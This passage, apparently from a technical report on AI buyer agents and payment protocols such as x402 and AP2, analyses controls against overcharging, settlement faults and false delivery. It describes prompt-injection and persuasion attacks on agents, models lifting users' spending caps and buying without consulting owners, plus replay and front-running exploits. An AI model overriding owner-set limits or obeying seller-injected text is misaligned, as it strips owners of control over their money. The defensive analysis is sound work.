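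Sellers can also train their agents to bargain. *Learning to Sell* (2026) used reinforcement learning to train a 30-billion-parameter model to sell three items to three buyers. Its score for the share of the gains from trade it captured rose from 0.19 to 0.34. The proportion of items it sold stayed at about 46 per cent, so it earned more by bargaining harder, not by selling more. Without this training, GPT-5.4 scored 0.20 and Kimi K2.6, which is far larger than the trained model, scored about 0.25.

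People may not notice when their agent bargains badly. In Anthropic's *Project Deal*, agents traded volunteers' real belongings, and Anthropic secretly varied which model represented each person. Volunteers represented by Claude Opus 4.5 got better outcomes than those represented by the weaker Claude Haiku 4.5, but the Haiku group didn't notice. According to The Decoder's *Anthropic says stronger AI models cut better deals*, the agents closed deals without checking with anyone, and people returned only to exchange the goods. This was a pilot with self-selected volunteers, but it suggests that owners can't rely on spotting bad deals afterwards.

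### Limits that the model cannot change

In tests by researchers at Cornell Tech and Yale, nine of ten frontier models lifted spending caps that users had set, according to PYMNTS's *Researchers Trick AI Agents Into Transferring User Funds* (2026). A cap doesn't reliably limit spending if the model can change it. A separate program, such as the wallet that holds the signing key, has to enforce the cap, and changing it must require something the agent can't access. *Parallelism or Concession?* (2026), a study of automated procurement, states the principle as "delegate language, but centrally optimize and enforce economic authority". The *FMF Issue Brief on Emerging Security Practices for AI Agents* (2026), from the Frontier Model Forum, an industry body, also points companies to deterministic controls in the infrastructure around the model.

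A budget is the simplest control of this kind. *Hardening x402* (2026) describes an attack in which a server answers with a price higher than the owner authorised, and an agent without a spending limit pays it. A cap on each payment stops one large overcharge, and a daily cap stops a long run of payments. *APEX* (2026) states the guarantee exactly. If the wallet checks each payment before settlement and refuses any that would take the total above *B*, then

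*c*₁ + *c*₂ + … ≤ *B*,

where *c*₁, *c*₂ and so on are the payments it accepts during the budget period. The guarantee holds whether the seller used persuasion, a false credential or an injected command, because the wallet never considers why the agent wants to pay. A seller can still take anything up to *B*.

### Five hundred small overcharges

Suppose the delivery-planning agent buys 500 weather readings a day at a listed price of one cent each, and its owner has capped each payment at five cents. The seller's server then starts charging five cents per reading. Every payment is within the cap, so the owner pays $25 a day instead of $5.

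A daily budget reduces this loss. If the true price is *p* and the seller charges *p*′, the most it can overcharge in a day is

*B* × (1 − *p*/*p*′).

With a budget of $6, the overcharge is $6 × (1 − 1/5) = $4.80. The wallet refuses payments after the first 120, so the agent doesn't get its other 380 readings. Missing those forecasts could easily cost the firm more than the overcharge.

A seller that guesses the budget can avoid this by charging 1.2 cents. All 500 payments then go through, totaling exactly $6, and the firm loses $1 a day, or $365 a year. A tighter budget would leave the seller less room to overcharge, but it would also stop honest purchases on busy days. Comparing the charge with the listed price of one cent catches the overcharge at the first payment.

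That comparison fails if the seller charges the correct price but sells the agent more than it needs. For example, a message claiming that every reading has expired might lead the agent to buy each one twice. A limit on the number of purchases or the daily budget would catch this.

*ActWithin* (Zheng, Wang and colleagues, 2026) shows why limiting the number of payments an agent can switch to another recipient differs from limiting their total amount. A firm approves four payments of 12, 4, 4 and 4 units, each with an alternative recipient, and lets its agent switch at most one. If the wallet instead capped the total amount switched, the cap would have to be at least 12 to allow the largest switch. Suppose the firm then decides to switch the payment of 12, but the wallet can't yet verify this. Even with a cap of 12, a compromised agent could pay the 12 to the old recipient and switch all three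 smaller payments, sending all 24 units to the wrong recipients. A limit of one switch reduces the worst case to 16 units. On more realistic sets of payments, the limit on number reduced the worst case by 3 to 17 per cent.

### Approved payees and checks against the offer

A list of approved payees stops a seller's message from redirecting money to an unknown address. It can't stop an approved seller from overcharging.

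The wallet can check the price and recipient against the offer even for new sellers, because it only needs to record what the agent saw when it chose them. In AP2, the merchant signs the checkout, so the software can compare the payment with a fixed offer. The basic x402 exchange has no separate signed offer, so the wallet would have to save the listed price and payment details before the agent sends its first request.

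Across 27 models, Louck and colleagues collected purchases that a merchant's false statements had already corrupted, and tested which checks catch which changes. Each check in the table stopped all the cases in its row.

| What the false statement changed | Cases | Check that stops it | Where the check falls short |
|---|---|---|---|
| The recipient of the payment | 634 | A list of approved payees | Honest new sellers aren't on the list |
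| The price, from $349 to $401.35 | 534 | A ceiling at the requested price | A looser ceiling lets the increase through |
| The contents, by adding an item | 597 | Comparing the cart with the products shown | A ceiling alone misses it because the total is unchanged |
| The choice, to a dearer product | 567 | A tight ceiling | A generous budget lets it through |

Checking carts against the products shown caught forgeries without rejecting any legitimate carts. But in a separate test, where a false claim had changed only the agent's choice, the check accepted all 68 carts because each contained a real product at its displayed price. For the same reason, the check can't detect a price that the agent agreed to after a high opening offer.

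### Mandates

AP2 uses two mandates for each purchase. A Checkout Mandate shows the merchant that the agent may buy a particular set of goods, and a Payment Mandate shows the payment companies that it may pay for them. If the user is present, they see the finished checkout and sign for it. Otherwise, the user signs an "open" mandate in advance, with constraints such as a budget and the allowed means of payment. The agent later signs a "closed" mandate for one specific purchase. The merchant and the payment companies must use ordinary code, not a language model, to check the closed mandate against the constraints.

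Mandates stop an attacker from changing the cart after it is signed or from using a stolen Payment Mandate for a different purchase. They also block any purchase that breaks the user's constraints, even if a seller's message persuaded the agent to attempt it.

Like any payment signature, a mandate proves authorisation but doesn't protect the reasoning behind it. A false claim about stock can lead the agent to choose a more expensive service within the budget without breaking any constraint. AP2's *Security and Privacy Considerations* assumes that preventing prompt injection is infeasible and treats every agent as a potential attacker. The protocol's defence is to limit what a manipulated agent can do.

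How much it limits depends on what the developer puts in the mandate. Louck and colleagues found that one of AP2's two sample agents, written for purchases with the user present, leaves the constraints empty. A developer who starts from that sample depends on the user to notice a bad purchase. (Who bears the loss after a tricked payment is a separate legal question.)

### Human approval

Asking a person to approve payments above a threshold can stop a large purchase caused by persuasion or injection, provided the person sees the real terms and considers them. AP2 therefore requires the screen where the user signs to run without a language model, because a model could repeat the seller's claims to the user.

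The wallet should apply the threshold, because models differ greatly in when they ask the user. *Preference Is Not Permission* (2026) tested shopping agents with a suitable product at an ordinary price from a seller with no ratings. Gemini 3.1 Pro never bought it without asking the user, two Gemini 2.5 models did so about a quarter of the time, and other models did so in 93 to 100 per cent of cases.

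A fixed threshold doesn't help with the weather readings, since nobody will approve 500 one-cent payments, but it could apply to the day's total instead. Louck and colleagues propose another rule, which requires approval when the user has set no budget and the agent picks a more expensive product than the cheapest one that meets the request. The rule flagged all 68 carts that had passed the other checks. It also interrupted legitimate purchases. Of 24 requests where the more expensive product was the right choice, the rule required approval for all 16 that stated no budget and none of the eight that did. The rule misses a poor service that is also the cheapest, and it fails if the user approves every prompt without reading it.

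### Keeping seller text away from the decision

The remaining control acts before the agent chooses, rather than limiting the damage from its choice. One component reads the seller's messages and extracts facts, and a separate program decides using only those facts.

*Anchor-and-Resume Concession Under Dynamic Pricing for LLM-Augmented Freight Negotiation* (2026) applies this to brokers who hire lorries. A formula sets every price offer, and a language model is needed only to translate between numbers and ordinary language. The carriers' messages are never an input to the formula, so an instruction hidden in one can't change how it calculates an offer. The formula also never withdrew an offer, whereas a language model that set its own prices did so 2.6 times per negotiation on average. The translation step is still vulnerable, because if a message made the model report the wrong number, the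 formula would use that number.

Sun and colleagues give a sufficient condition for a decision to be fully robust to persuasion. In their model, the agent reports a bid

*b* = *f*(*v*, *τ*),

where *v* is what the service is worth to the buyer, *τ* is a set of attested facts in a standard form, and *f* is a fixed rule. The buyer must settle *v* before the seller sends anything. The agent must also commit to *f* in advance, and *f* must always give the same answer for the same inputs. Finally, any two messages that convey the same facts must produce the same *τ*.

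In the proof, if the seller replaces one message with another that conveys the same facts, *τ* stays the same. The value *v* can't change because the buyer has already fixed it, and *f* can't change because the agent has already committed to it. The bid therefore stays the same, as manipulation resistance requires.

For the 10 USDC job, the firm could fix the value of the cleaned file at 14 USDC. Its rule might then consider only sellers that found at least 95 per cent of duplicates in a registry's tests, and accept the cheapest offer below 14 USDC. Praise, urgency and injected commands would have no effect, because the rule has no input for them. An invented certificate would also fail, unless the registry had attested it. A high opening price couldn't change the value the firm had set, although the rule should use the seller's final price.

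Where the condition doesn't fully hold, Sun and colleagues calculate the loss that partial influence can cause. They consider a second-price auction, in which the highest bidder wins and pays the second-highest bid, and assume that messages can shift each bid by at most *δ*. The item can then go to a buyer who values it up to 2*δ* less than the buyer who values it most. A seller can also profit without changing the winner. Suppose two agents value an hour of computing at $10 and $9, and the seller's messages add 50 cents to both bids. The same agent wins but pays $9.50 instead of $9. If the messages add $1.50 to both bids, the winner pays $10.50 for something it values at $10.

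The condition is hard to meet in an open market. Someone has to attest the facts, and few registries attest price, accuracy or reliability. If a language model extracts the facts from the seller's messages, it may accept false ones, as the Gemini models did with the claims about stock. A fixed rule, like fixed data fields, can also overlook an honest seller's unusual strengths. In the data-cleaning job, someone still has to judge the two-page summary, and whoever judges it may also be open to persuasion.

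## Does a completed payment guarantee that the service arrives?

A completed x402 payment proves only that the money was transferred. A buyer agent can choose an honest-looking seller, pay the listed price to the right address, and still get an error or nothing.

This can happen in x402 because a blockchain payment takes longer to become final than a web server takes to answer a request, and the server can't take back its answer. The facilitator has to submit the transfer, and the network has to include it in a block. For a short time after that, the network may still replace the block with one that leaves the transfer out (a reorganisation). Until the payment is final, the server's record of whether the buyer has paid can differ from the blockchain's.

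Card payments handle a similar delay with a hold, in which the bank sets the amount aside when the shop authorises the card and the shop collects it later. Wang, Yang and colleagues point out in *When HTTP 402 Meets the Blockchain* (2026) that x402 has no such guarantee. The facilitator checks the signature and the buyer's balance at one moment, and either party's position can change before settlement.

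### Paying and being refused

A signed x402 payment specifies the seller as the recipient but not who may submit it, so anyone who has it can submit it. Along with the other terms of payment, it contains a nonce, a number that the token contract accepts only once.

Li and colleagues, who also tested crafted x402 listings, used this gap to make a buyer pay without receiving the service on Base Sepolia, a test network whose tokens have no value. The buyer sent a signed payment to a live service, but a second party that had seen the payment submitted it to the USDC contract first. The transfer succeeded, and the buyer paid 0.0001 test USDC. When the service then tried to settle, the contract rejected the payment because its nonce had already been used, and the service returned status 402, "Payment Required". This single trace shows that the attack is possible, but not how often it happens.

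An outsider would gain little from it, because the money still goes to the seller and the outsider pays a network fee of about a cent. The outsider also has to see the payment in time, and according to Ling and colleagues, the blockchains that x402 uses have no public queue of pending transfers to watch. Only the programs that handle the web request, such as a proxy, a logging tool or the seller's own server, would then see the payment in time.

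The seller has a much stronger motive, because it could submit the payment itself, reply that payment is still required, and keep the money. If the agent's software pays automatically whenever it receives a 402 response, it may sign a second payment and lose twice the price.

An honest seller can cause the same loss by accident. The facilitator waits only a limited time for the blockchain to confirm a transfer. After that, the facilitator reports that settlement failed, even though the transfer may still go through. A server that delivers only after successful settlement will then refuse a buyer that has paid. Ling and colleagues cite a developer's report of a similar timeout problem on Base, one of the main x402 networks.

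Even without these technical faults, a dishonest server can collect a payment and return an error message, because the normal x402 sequence settles payment before delivery. Nobody seems to have measured how often this happens. Li and colleagues leave fully malicious servers out of their analysis, and the attackers in Ling and colleagues' study are buyers, eavesdroppers and whoever controls the order of blockchain transactions. Most of this research is about protecting sellers from buyers.

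### A signature that does not name the purchase

The signature doesn't cover the resource being bought, so a payment signed for one service can be used to buy another from the same seller at the same price. Ling and colleagues tried this 100 times against a test merchant, and it worked every time.

The loss depends on who makes the switch. A buyer can use it to get around a sales limit or an access rule, although the seller still receives the full price. Someone who intercepts a payment can spend it on a service for themselves, and the buyer then loses the money and gets no result. The gap also weakens the buyer's position in a dispute, because the signed payment doesn't show what the agent ordered. It would look the same for anything else the seller offers at that price.

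Many sellers meet the basic condition for this attack. Ling and colleagues examined all 24,875 resources then listed in Coinbase's registry and found that 331 of 868 hosts offered several resources at the same price. One host had 178 resources that a single payment could in principle buy. They didn't try the attack on these hosts, and some of the hosts may run their own checks.

The x402 specification leaves that check to software development kits, the ready-made code with which developers add x402 to a service. None of the four official Coinbase kits that Ling and colleagues examined did it soundly:

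- The TypeScript and Python kits compared only the network and the type of payment.
- The Java kit compared the requested address with a field that the signature doesn't cover, so an attacker could edit the field to match.
- The Go kit relied on the facilitator, which doesn't know which resource the buyer requested.

A buyer can lose more under x402's "upto" scheme, in which the buyer signs a maximum amount and the seller draws on it as needed. The separate deductions carry no nonce, so an eavesdropper can reuse a captured authorisation. Ling and colleagues calculate that an eavesdropper who captures a $1.00 authorisation could make up to 99 further calls at one cent each, and their replay attack succeeded in all ten trials. The scheme is still rare, with 39 resources from eight merchants in the registry.

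### Why sellers want the money first

The gap between verification and settlement can also leave sellers unpaid. The blockchain accepts each nonce only once, but a server that keeps no record of used payments may deliver the service for every copy of the same payment. Li and colleagues sent 1,000 simultaneous copies of a $0.001 payment to a live test service. In the most successful round, the service delivered 248 times and received one payment.

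Careful services avoid delivering more than once for a single payment. Hwang and Choi (2026), in *Exploiting the Two-Phase Gap in the x402 Protocol for Autonomous AI Payments*, sent bursts of ten identical payments to seven public services. Five delivered only once per burst, while the other two delivered between two and ten times, though only one payment settled each time. Ling and colleagues, using Coinbase's own facilitator on Base, got a duplicate delivery in 3 of 50 rounds, and never more than two deliveries for one payment.

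Some software delivers paid content before the payment settles. Wang and colleagues found that Coinbase's kit for Flask, a Python web framework, returned the content straight after verification, even if settlement later failed. Waiting for the facilitator to report a settlement doesn't fully protect the seller either. They tested 15 facilitators, which handled 99 per cent of x402 transactions, and each broke at least one of eight security rules. They confirmed that a buyer could obtain a service without paying at two of them, one of which reported a successful settlement for a buyer whose balance was too low.

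A reorganisation can also erase a payment after delivery. In Li and colleagues' simulations, up to 5.18 per cent of early deliveries went unpaid, but only when they set the chance of a reorganisation at 5 per cent. They saw no natural reorganisations during their tests on Base Sepolia, so these figures are a poor estimate of the risk on a live network.

The simplest leak comes from caching, not the blockchain. Web servers and delivery networks often keep copies of pages to answer later visitors faster, and they may keep a page that somebody paid for. When Li and colleagues turned on caching in nginx, a popular web server, all 1,000 unpaid requests received the stored paid content. Adding a standard instruction not to store the response reduced that number to zero.

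### Protocol, software kit or deployment

Ling and colleagues sort faults by the layer that causes them. A protocol fault affects every program that follows the specification. A fault in a software kit affects only services built with that kit, and a deployment fault comes from an operator's choices. The table applies this scheme to the main faults, each found by at least one of the three analyses.

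| Fault | Who loses | Where it lies |
|---|---|---|
| Anyone who holds a signed payment can submit it | Buyer | Protocol |
| The signature leaves out the resource | Buyer or seller | Protocol, with no sound check in the kits |
| The facilitator reports failure, then the payment goes through | Buyer | Kits and timeout settings |
| One payment buys several deliveries | Seller | Kits that keep no record of used payments |
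| Delivery comes before settlement | Seller | Some kits and some deployments |
| A cache gives away paid content | Seller | Deployment, though kits could prevent it by default |
| The facilitator accepts an invalid payment | Seller | The facilitator's own code |

Two of the buyer's main risks come from the payment protocol, x402. For fixed-price payments, it specifies a type of USDC transfer that anyone can submit, even though the token standard includes a warning against using that type when another program calls the transfer. A seller can install better software and still receive payments with this weakness.

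### Changing when the buyer pays

A seller worried about unpaid work can ask for the money before starting work. In October 2026, Sun and colleagues tested what this changes, using the official x402 code on a private blockchain. Their service computed a document's digest, a short fingerprint of its contents, and recorded each request it completed. They compared three arrangements across eleven conditions. The default verified the payment, did the work and then settled. The second settled before the work began. The third also settled first, and had the buyer sign a commitment to the particular request.

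| Arrangement | Work done without payment | Payment accepted for the wrong resource | Payment taken without the work |
|---|---|---|---|
| Default order | 2 of 2 | 1 of 1 | 0 of 2 |
| Payment first | 0 of 2 | 1 of 1 | 2 of 2 |
| Payment first, tied to the request | 0 of 2 | 0 of 1 | 2 of 2 |

The counts are small because the researchers built each fault on purpose to see whether it would get through. The counts don't measure how often such faults occur.

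With the steps in their default order, the researchers made the payment fail after verification. The service withheld its response, but it had already done and recorded the work. If the work is only producing a digest, the seller loses a little computing time. The failure matters more if the work has an outside effect, such as placing an order, because the buyer may benefit without seeing the response. Wang and colleagues found that none of Coinbase's seven reference server kits can undo such effects when settlement fails.

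Paying first removed the unpaid work, but it meant the buyer had already paid when the service failed. The retry that Sun and colleagues tested didn't restore the service. Tying the payment to the request stopped the switch between resources but didn't fix the failed service.

The zero for the default order means only that the service did the work whenever it was paid, not that the buyer received the result. The server still settles the payment before it replies, so a dishonest seller can do the work, take the money and send nothing.

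In the default order, where the seller works before settlement, the seller loses roughly *s* × *c* per request on average, where *s* is the chance that settlement fails after the work and *c* is the cost of the work. If the buyer pays first, the buyer loses roughly *f* × *p* on average, where *f* is the chance that the service fails after payment and *p* is the price. Suppose the 10 USDC data-cleaning job costs the seller $6 to do, and both chances are 2 per cent. The average loss per job is then 12 cents for the seller in the default order, or 20 cents for the buyer if the buyer pays first. A weather lookup costs almost nothing to provide, so its seller can easily afford to work first.

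Dishonest parties can raise these chances, however. A buyer can raise *s* by emptying its wallet after verification, and a seller can raise *f* to 1. Changing the payment order therefore moves the risk from one party to the other without removing it. The August 2026 text of version 2 of the x402 specification distinguishes three payment flows: authorization, upfront and escrow. Only escrow holds the money back from both sides while the work is under way.

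### Fixes for particular faults

A server can record a payment's identifier before it delivers anything and refuse to deliver again for the same payment. In Li and colleagues' local tests, this ended duplicate deliveries. But an honest buyer whose connection dropped before the answer arrived would have paid and received nothing. Hwang and Choi recommend that the same payment always lead to the same outcome. A server that saved its answer and resent it on request would protect that buyer too.

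The x402 project has adopted part of this fix. In March 2026 it added code for Solana that keeps each in-progress payment on record for two minutes. Two months later, an equivalent for Base and other Ethereum-type networks was still only a proposal in Ling and colleagues' paper.

Ling and colleagues propose request binding, in which the buyer signs a digest of the complete web request, including its address and contents. The signature would be invalid for any other request, however carefully the seller's kit checked it, so an intercepted payment could not buy anything else. The buyer could also show what it had ordered. Sun and colleagues had to add request binding as an extension for their October tests. Without it, the official code accepted the switched resource.

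**Facilitator-bound settlement.** The signed payment can also name the facilitator allowed to submit it, so that the contract rejects submissions from anyone else. This would have blocked the attack on Base Sepolia. When Li and colleagues published their analysis in May 2026, x402 already had this protection in its contract for payments up to a ceiling, but not in the matching contract for fixed prices or in ordinary USDC transfers. The protection does not help if the seller and the named facilitator work together.

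**Waiting longer for larger payments.** A reorganisation becomes less likely to remove a payment as more blocks follow it. In Li and colleagues' model, the chance of losing a payment after *k* blocks is about

*ε*(*k*) = e^(−*αk*),

where *α* depends on the blockchain. A server picks the risk it will accept and waits for the smallest *k* that meets it. For Base, they recommend at least three blocks for anything worth less than $1, to keep the risk below 1 in 100, and at least twelve for anything above $10, to keep it below 1 in 10,000. The second figure seems very cautious. If three blocks bring the risk below 1 in 100, the same formula puts six blocks below 1 in 10,000.

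The typical wait in their tests was 6 seconds for three blocks and 25 seconds for twelve. A 25-second wait hardly matters for cleaning 40,000 records, but 6 seconds would make a weather lookup several times slower. The wait protects only the seller, by ensuring that it keeps the money. None of the three software kits that Li and colleagues audited in May waited for more than one block.

In July 2026 the x402 Foundation published a specification for an extension for signed offers and receipts. An offer records the payment terms, and a receipt records the transfer or delivery. Sun and colleagues note that neither shows that the work is acceptable.

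The offer is probably more useful to a buyer than the receipt. It gives the wallet signed terms to check a payment against, instead of a saved copy of the listing. A seller that keeps the money without delivering can withhold the receipt or sign a false one. A missing receipt also doesn't prove that nothing arrived, since a dishonest buyer could hide a receipt it was given. Offers and receipts are an extension, so a buyer can't assume that every seller supports them.

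Wang and colleagues reported the 31 vulnerabilities they found to the affected companies, and say that the companies, including Coinbase, adopted mitigations. Version 2 of x402 added a callback for sellers' software, but the callback is not specified as a way to undo work after a failed settlement, so each developer still has to write the code for that.

### What the buyer's wallet can check

When a seller says a fixed-price payment failed, the buyer agent's wallet can check, because the USDC contract records which nonces have been used. If the nonce is unused, the wallet should wait until the signature expires before signing a replacement, because someone could still submit the original payment until then. This rule would prevent double payment after a facilitator's timeout or when a seller secretly submits the payment itself. A program outside the language model should enforce it, because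 a seller could use an error message to urge the agent to pay again immediately.

If the lookup shows the money has moved, the agent knows it has paid for a result it never received. It can ask the seller to send the result or refund the price, but an ordinary x402 payment gives it no way to force the seller to do either. It can also stop buying from that seller.

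## How can a buyer check that it received what it paid for?

A buyer agent easily notices when nothing arrives, but it may not notice when the seller returns something that looks right and isn't what the listing promised, such as a temperature the seller made up.

### Five kinds of false delivery

| False claim | Example | What can expose it |
|---|---|---|
| Nothing useful delivered | An empty file sold as a cleaned one | A direct check of the output |
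| Stale or invented data | Yesterday's temperature sold as the current one | Comparison with an independent source |
| A cheaper AI model than advertised | A small model answers questions sold as the work of a large one | A statistical audit, or proof of which model ran |
| Overstated usage | A bill for more computing time or text than the job used | A meter that the seller doesn't control |
| Completion claimed without evidence | A message that a backup has finished, with no backup | Looking for the effect itself, for example by downloading part of the backup |

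Sun and colleagues distinguish tasks with a checkable acceptance condition, such as the sorting in the 10 USDC data-cleaning job, from tasks that need judgement, such as writing the summary in the same job. The methods below suit work that a program can check and services that can prove which program they ran.

A check can accept faulty work or fail to accept good work. Sun and colleagues therefore require a check to limit how much faulty work it accepts and to let honest sellers get their work accepted in reasonable time and at reasonable cost. Of the twelve systems and standards they compared, seven meet the requirement on faulty work only in part or with extra assumptions, and five don't meet it.

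### Checking the output directly

The cheapest method is a program that tests the output against the acceptance condition. Suppose the two sides agree that supplier records are duplicates if they share a tax number, and that the seller must keep one record for each number. The buyer's program would then do three things:

1. Compare each record with the next one to confirm the order.
2. Confirm that no tax number appears twice.
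3. Confirm that every tax number in the original file still appears, in a record that matches an original.

Without the last step, a seller could pass by returning a single record, since one record is always sorted and free of duplicates. An ordinary computer can run all three tests on 40,000 records in seconds. The method assumes only that the condition captures what the buyer wants. This condition would still accept a file that lists the same supplier under two tax numbers.

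Direct checks are weaker for the weather lookup, because a dishonest seller can easily invent a plausible temperature with a recent timestamp. The buyer needs information from another source to check the answer.

### Buying the same answer twice

The agent can buy the same reading from another seller and compare the two, which raises the cost from one cent to two. Two accurate weather stations in San Francisco can differ by several degrees, so the comparison has to allow for differences of that size. If the readings differ by more, at least one is probably wrong, and a third purchase may show which.

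Agreement between sellers is evidence only if they are independent. Two Sybil identities can return the same invented temperature, and two honest sellers can resell the same faulty data. Paying a second seller for every reading is also hard to justify when readings are so cheap, so a second purchase makes more sense as an occasional check or when a wrong answer would cause a large loss.

### Random checks against known answers

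An agent that buys often can check a random sample of its purchases against answers it knows or can find out. If a check always catches a false answer, a seller that cheats on a fraction *f* of calls passes all *n* checks with probability (1 − *f*)ⁿ, the same formula as for trial calls.

If a seller cheats on 5 per cent of calls, a buyer that checks 60 calls has a 1 − 0.95⁶⁰, or about 95 per cent, chance of catching at least one cheat. The buyer needs 299 checks to have the same chance of catching a seller that cheats on 1 per cent of calls.

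The formula fails if the seller can recognise the checks and answer only those honestly, for instance because the test questions always ask about the same few cities. It is safer for the agent to pick readings at random after they arrive and compare them with a trusted source, such as a national weather service. The seller can't know in advance which readings will be checked, and the agent doesn't have to buy extra ones.

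If a reading and a comparison each cost one cent, 60 comparisons cost 60 cents. A firm that buys 500 readings a day spends $150 in 30 days, so the comparisons add 0.4 per cent to its bill. For an agent that needs only one reading, they would cost 60 times as much as the reading itself.

Spreading 60 checks over 30 days also delays detection. At two checks a day, the agent needs ten days on average to catch a seller that cheats on 5 per cent of calls. By then the agent has bought about 250 false readings for $2.50, and may have acted on them.

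If an honest seller makes mistakes 1 per cent of the time, an agent that runs 60 checks and drops sellers after one error has a 45 per cent chance of dropping that seller. Waiting for three errors reduces the chance of dropping an honest seller to about 2 per cent, but it also reduces the chance of catching a seller that cheats 5 per cent of the time from 95 to 58 per cent. More checks can improve both figures.

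### Re-execution by a third party

A buyer can check a computation by having a third party run the same program again on the same input and compare the outputs. The seller has to say which program, version and settings it used, and someone has to keep the input. Repeating every job takes about as much computing as the original work, while repeating a random 5 per cent of jobs takes about a twentieth of that on average.

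A match shows that the declared program produces this output from this input. The buyer has to trust the third party, which may also see private data such as the supplier file. The program must also give the same result each time, and language models often don't. *API-TAIL* (Mei, Tian and colleagues, 2026) cites experiments in which different serving software changed a model's outputs even though its weights (the numbers that define the model) and settings stayed the same. Comparisons of AI output therefore have to allow some differences, which gives a dishonest seller some room to cheat.

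### Attestation by a trusted execution environment

A trusted execution environment (TEE), a protected area of a processor, lets a seller prove which program it ran without a repeat. The process has four steps:

1. The processor loads the program into protected memory and computes a short fingerprint of it.
2. The program runs there, where the seller's other software can't read or change it.
3. The processor signs a report containing the program's fingerprint and a message, such as a fingerprint of the input and output. The signing key traces back to the chip's manufacturer.
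4. The buyer checks the signature and compares the program's fingerprint with the one it expected.

Tying each payment to the execution of a service can be fast enough for small purchases. *A402* (Li, Wang and colleagues, 2026) describes a prototype that does this using TEEs. It handled up to 2,875 requests a second with a delay of about 350 milliseconds, less than an ordinary x402 purchase usually takes.

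The buyer has to trust the manufacturer, its signing system and the chip's defences. The guarantees in *A402* do not cover side-channel attacks, which infer secrets from signs such as timing, or other weaknesses specific to TEEs. These exclusions matter because the seller may physically control the machine that is supposed to constrain it.

### Zero-knowledge proofs

A cryptographic proof lets the buyer rely on mathematics instead of trusting the chip. The seller commits to a program or model by publishing a fingerprint of it. The seller then runs the computation, expresses the steps as equations, and produces a proof that the values it used satisfy them. The buyer checks the proof against the input, the output and the published fingerprint. A zero-knowledge proof reveals nothing else, so a seller can keep its model's weights secret.

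The buyer still needs to know that the fingerprint belongs to the advertised model. Anyone can compute the fingerprint of a model with public weights, but for a closed model the buyer has to rely on the developer. The equations also have to represent the program correctly.

Proving that a model was run correctly takes much longer than running it. *Towards Verifiable AI with Lightweight Cryptographic Proofs of Inference* (2026) tested zkLLM, an established system, on a model with 7 billion parameters. zkLLM took 388 seconds to prove one run and 2.4 seconds to check the proof. *Infrastructure for Verifiable AI* (November 2026) compared published systems and found proving times of about 0.02 to 0.9 seconds per token. Among the systems that also reported how long the model takes without a proof, proving took 10 to 1,000 times as long.

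Proving time is falling quickly. *Sable* (2026) reports proofs for a 32-billion-parameter model that take 40 to 64 times less time per parameter and token than zkLLM's published result. That works out to roughly 0.015 to 0.024 seconds per token. Part of the gain comes from faster hardware. Sable doesn't yet hide the model's weights, but according to *Sable*, a system called FlashProve does so at similar speeds on shorter texts.

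Faster methods give weaker guarantees. *Seal, Then Sample* (2026) proves only randomly chosen pieces of a computation. In a test on a small model, proving five random pieces took 22 per cent as long as proving everything, but if one piece was false, the sample would include it only 11 per cent of the time. A seller that falsified one piece of every answer would have an even chance of being caught within about six answers. The protocol in *Lightweight Cryptographic Proofs* commits to a whole run in 5.8 milliseconds and takes 12 milliseconds to check, but it relies on an assumption about how models' internal values differ instead of standard cryptographic assumptions.

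### Results that stand unless someone challenges them

A seller can also post a bond with its result. The result stands unless someone challenges it before a deadline. A challenger repeats the computation and reports any difference. A third party or a blockchain contract then checks the disputed result, and the side that was wrong loses money. If nobody challenges the result, the method costs almost nothing beyond the money tied up in the bond. The agent can use data such as a weather reading immediately, while the payment is on hold.

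This works only if someone with the right data actually checks, and can get a challenge through before the deadline. If a check costs *c*, a fraction *f* of results are false and a successful challenge earns *R*, checking pays when

*f* × *R* > *c*.

If each check costs one cent and 5 per cent of results are false, the reward for finding a false result has to exceed 20 cents, or twenty times the price of the lookup. If the threat works so well that only one result in a thousand is false, the reward has to exceed $10. Good deterrence removes the challengers' income, so somebody may have to pay them to keep checking.

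### What a proof of execution leaves open

Proof that a program ran does not show that the task was done. A TEE can correctly attest that a data-cleaning program turned one file into another even if the program has a bug, the seller gave it the wrong file, or it found only half of the duplicates. Similarly, proof that a language model wrote a summary does not show that the summary is accurate.

A proof of execution establishes that *y* = *P*(*x*), where *P* is the program, *x* the input and *y* the output. The buyer wants to know whether the output meets its acceptance condition, *A*(*x*, *y*). The proof shows this only if *P* always produces acceptable output or the proved statement includes *A*. For the supplier file, the statement would have to identify the buyer's original file and include the conditions that the output is sorted, has no repeated tax number and leaves out no supplier.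 Sun and colleagues accept a zero-knowledge proof of correct sorting as sound evidence of delivery, but only for the sorting.

A buyer that has both files can check such a condition itself, without a proof. A proof is more useful where the files aren't available, such as in an escrow contract that releases payment only if the condition is met.

Outside data raises a similar problem. A TEE could attest that a program fetched a reading from a named weather service and passed it on unchanged. The buyer would then know that the seller hadn't made up the reading, but the weather service could still have got it wrong.

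### Checking a one-cent purchase

The table compares the extra cost for a service priced at 0.01 USDC. The proof's cost is calculated from proving times in *Infrastructure for Verifiable AI*, assuming a 500-token AI answer and a graphics processor that costs $2 an hour.

| Method | Extra cost per one-cent purchase |
|---|---|
| Direct check of the output | Practically nothing |
| Same answer from another seller | 1 cent |
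| 60 random one-cent comparisons in 15,000 purchases | 0.004 cents on average |
| Re-execution of every call | About the seller's own computing cost, plus a fee |
| TEE attestation | Little delay; the seller needs suitable hardware |
| Zero-knowledge proof | About 0.6 to 25 cents |
| Challenge period | Almost nothing for the buyer, unless it has to fund the challengers |

At these prices, random checks are the best value for an agent that buys the same thing repeatedly. A 25-cent proof isn't worth buying for a one-cent answer, but it would add only 2.5 per cent to the cost of a 10 USDC job that required the same amount of computation. A larger computation would cost more to prove.

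### A cheaper model than advertised

A seller of AI answers can save money by using a smaller model than the one it charges for. *Are You Getting What You Pay For?* (2025) calls this model substitution and gives the example of a model with 70 billion parameters replacing one with 405 billion. Any single answer may look fine, and a seller can also mix answers from the advertised model with answers from the substitute, or try to recognise test questions and use the advertised model for those.

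The best evidence that buyers don't always receive what they paid for comes from "shadow APIs", unofficial resellers of access to well-known models. In *Real Money, Fake Models*, Zhang, Jiang and colleagues (2026) found 17 of them used in 187 research papers. They tested eight models at each of three resellers using fingerprinting, which identifies a model from its answers to chosen questions. Eleven of the 24 models tested (46 per cent) appeared to be different from the one advertised. One sold as GPT-5 appeared to be GLM-4-9B, a small open model.

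These results don't show that 46 per cent of sellers cheat, because the three resellers were chosen partly for their popularity. Also, four of the eleven mismatches pointed to a newer or larger model than the buyer had ordered, which probably wouldn't save the seller money. In a controlled test, the fingerprinting method wrongly flagged 3 per cent of honest cases and missed 5 per cent of substitutions. A more general statistical comparison missed 19 per cent of substitutions.

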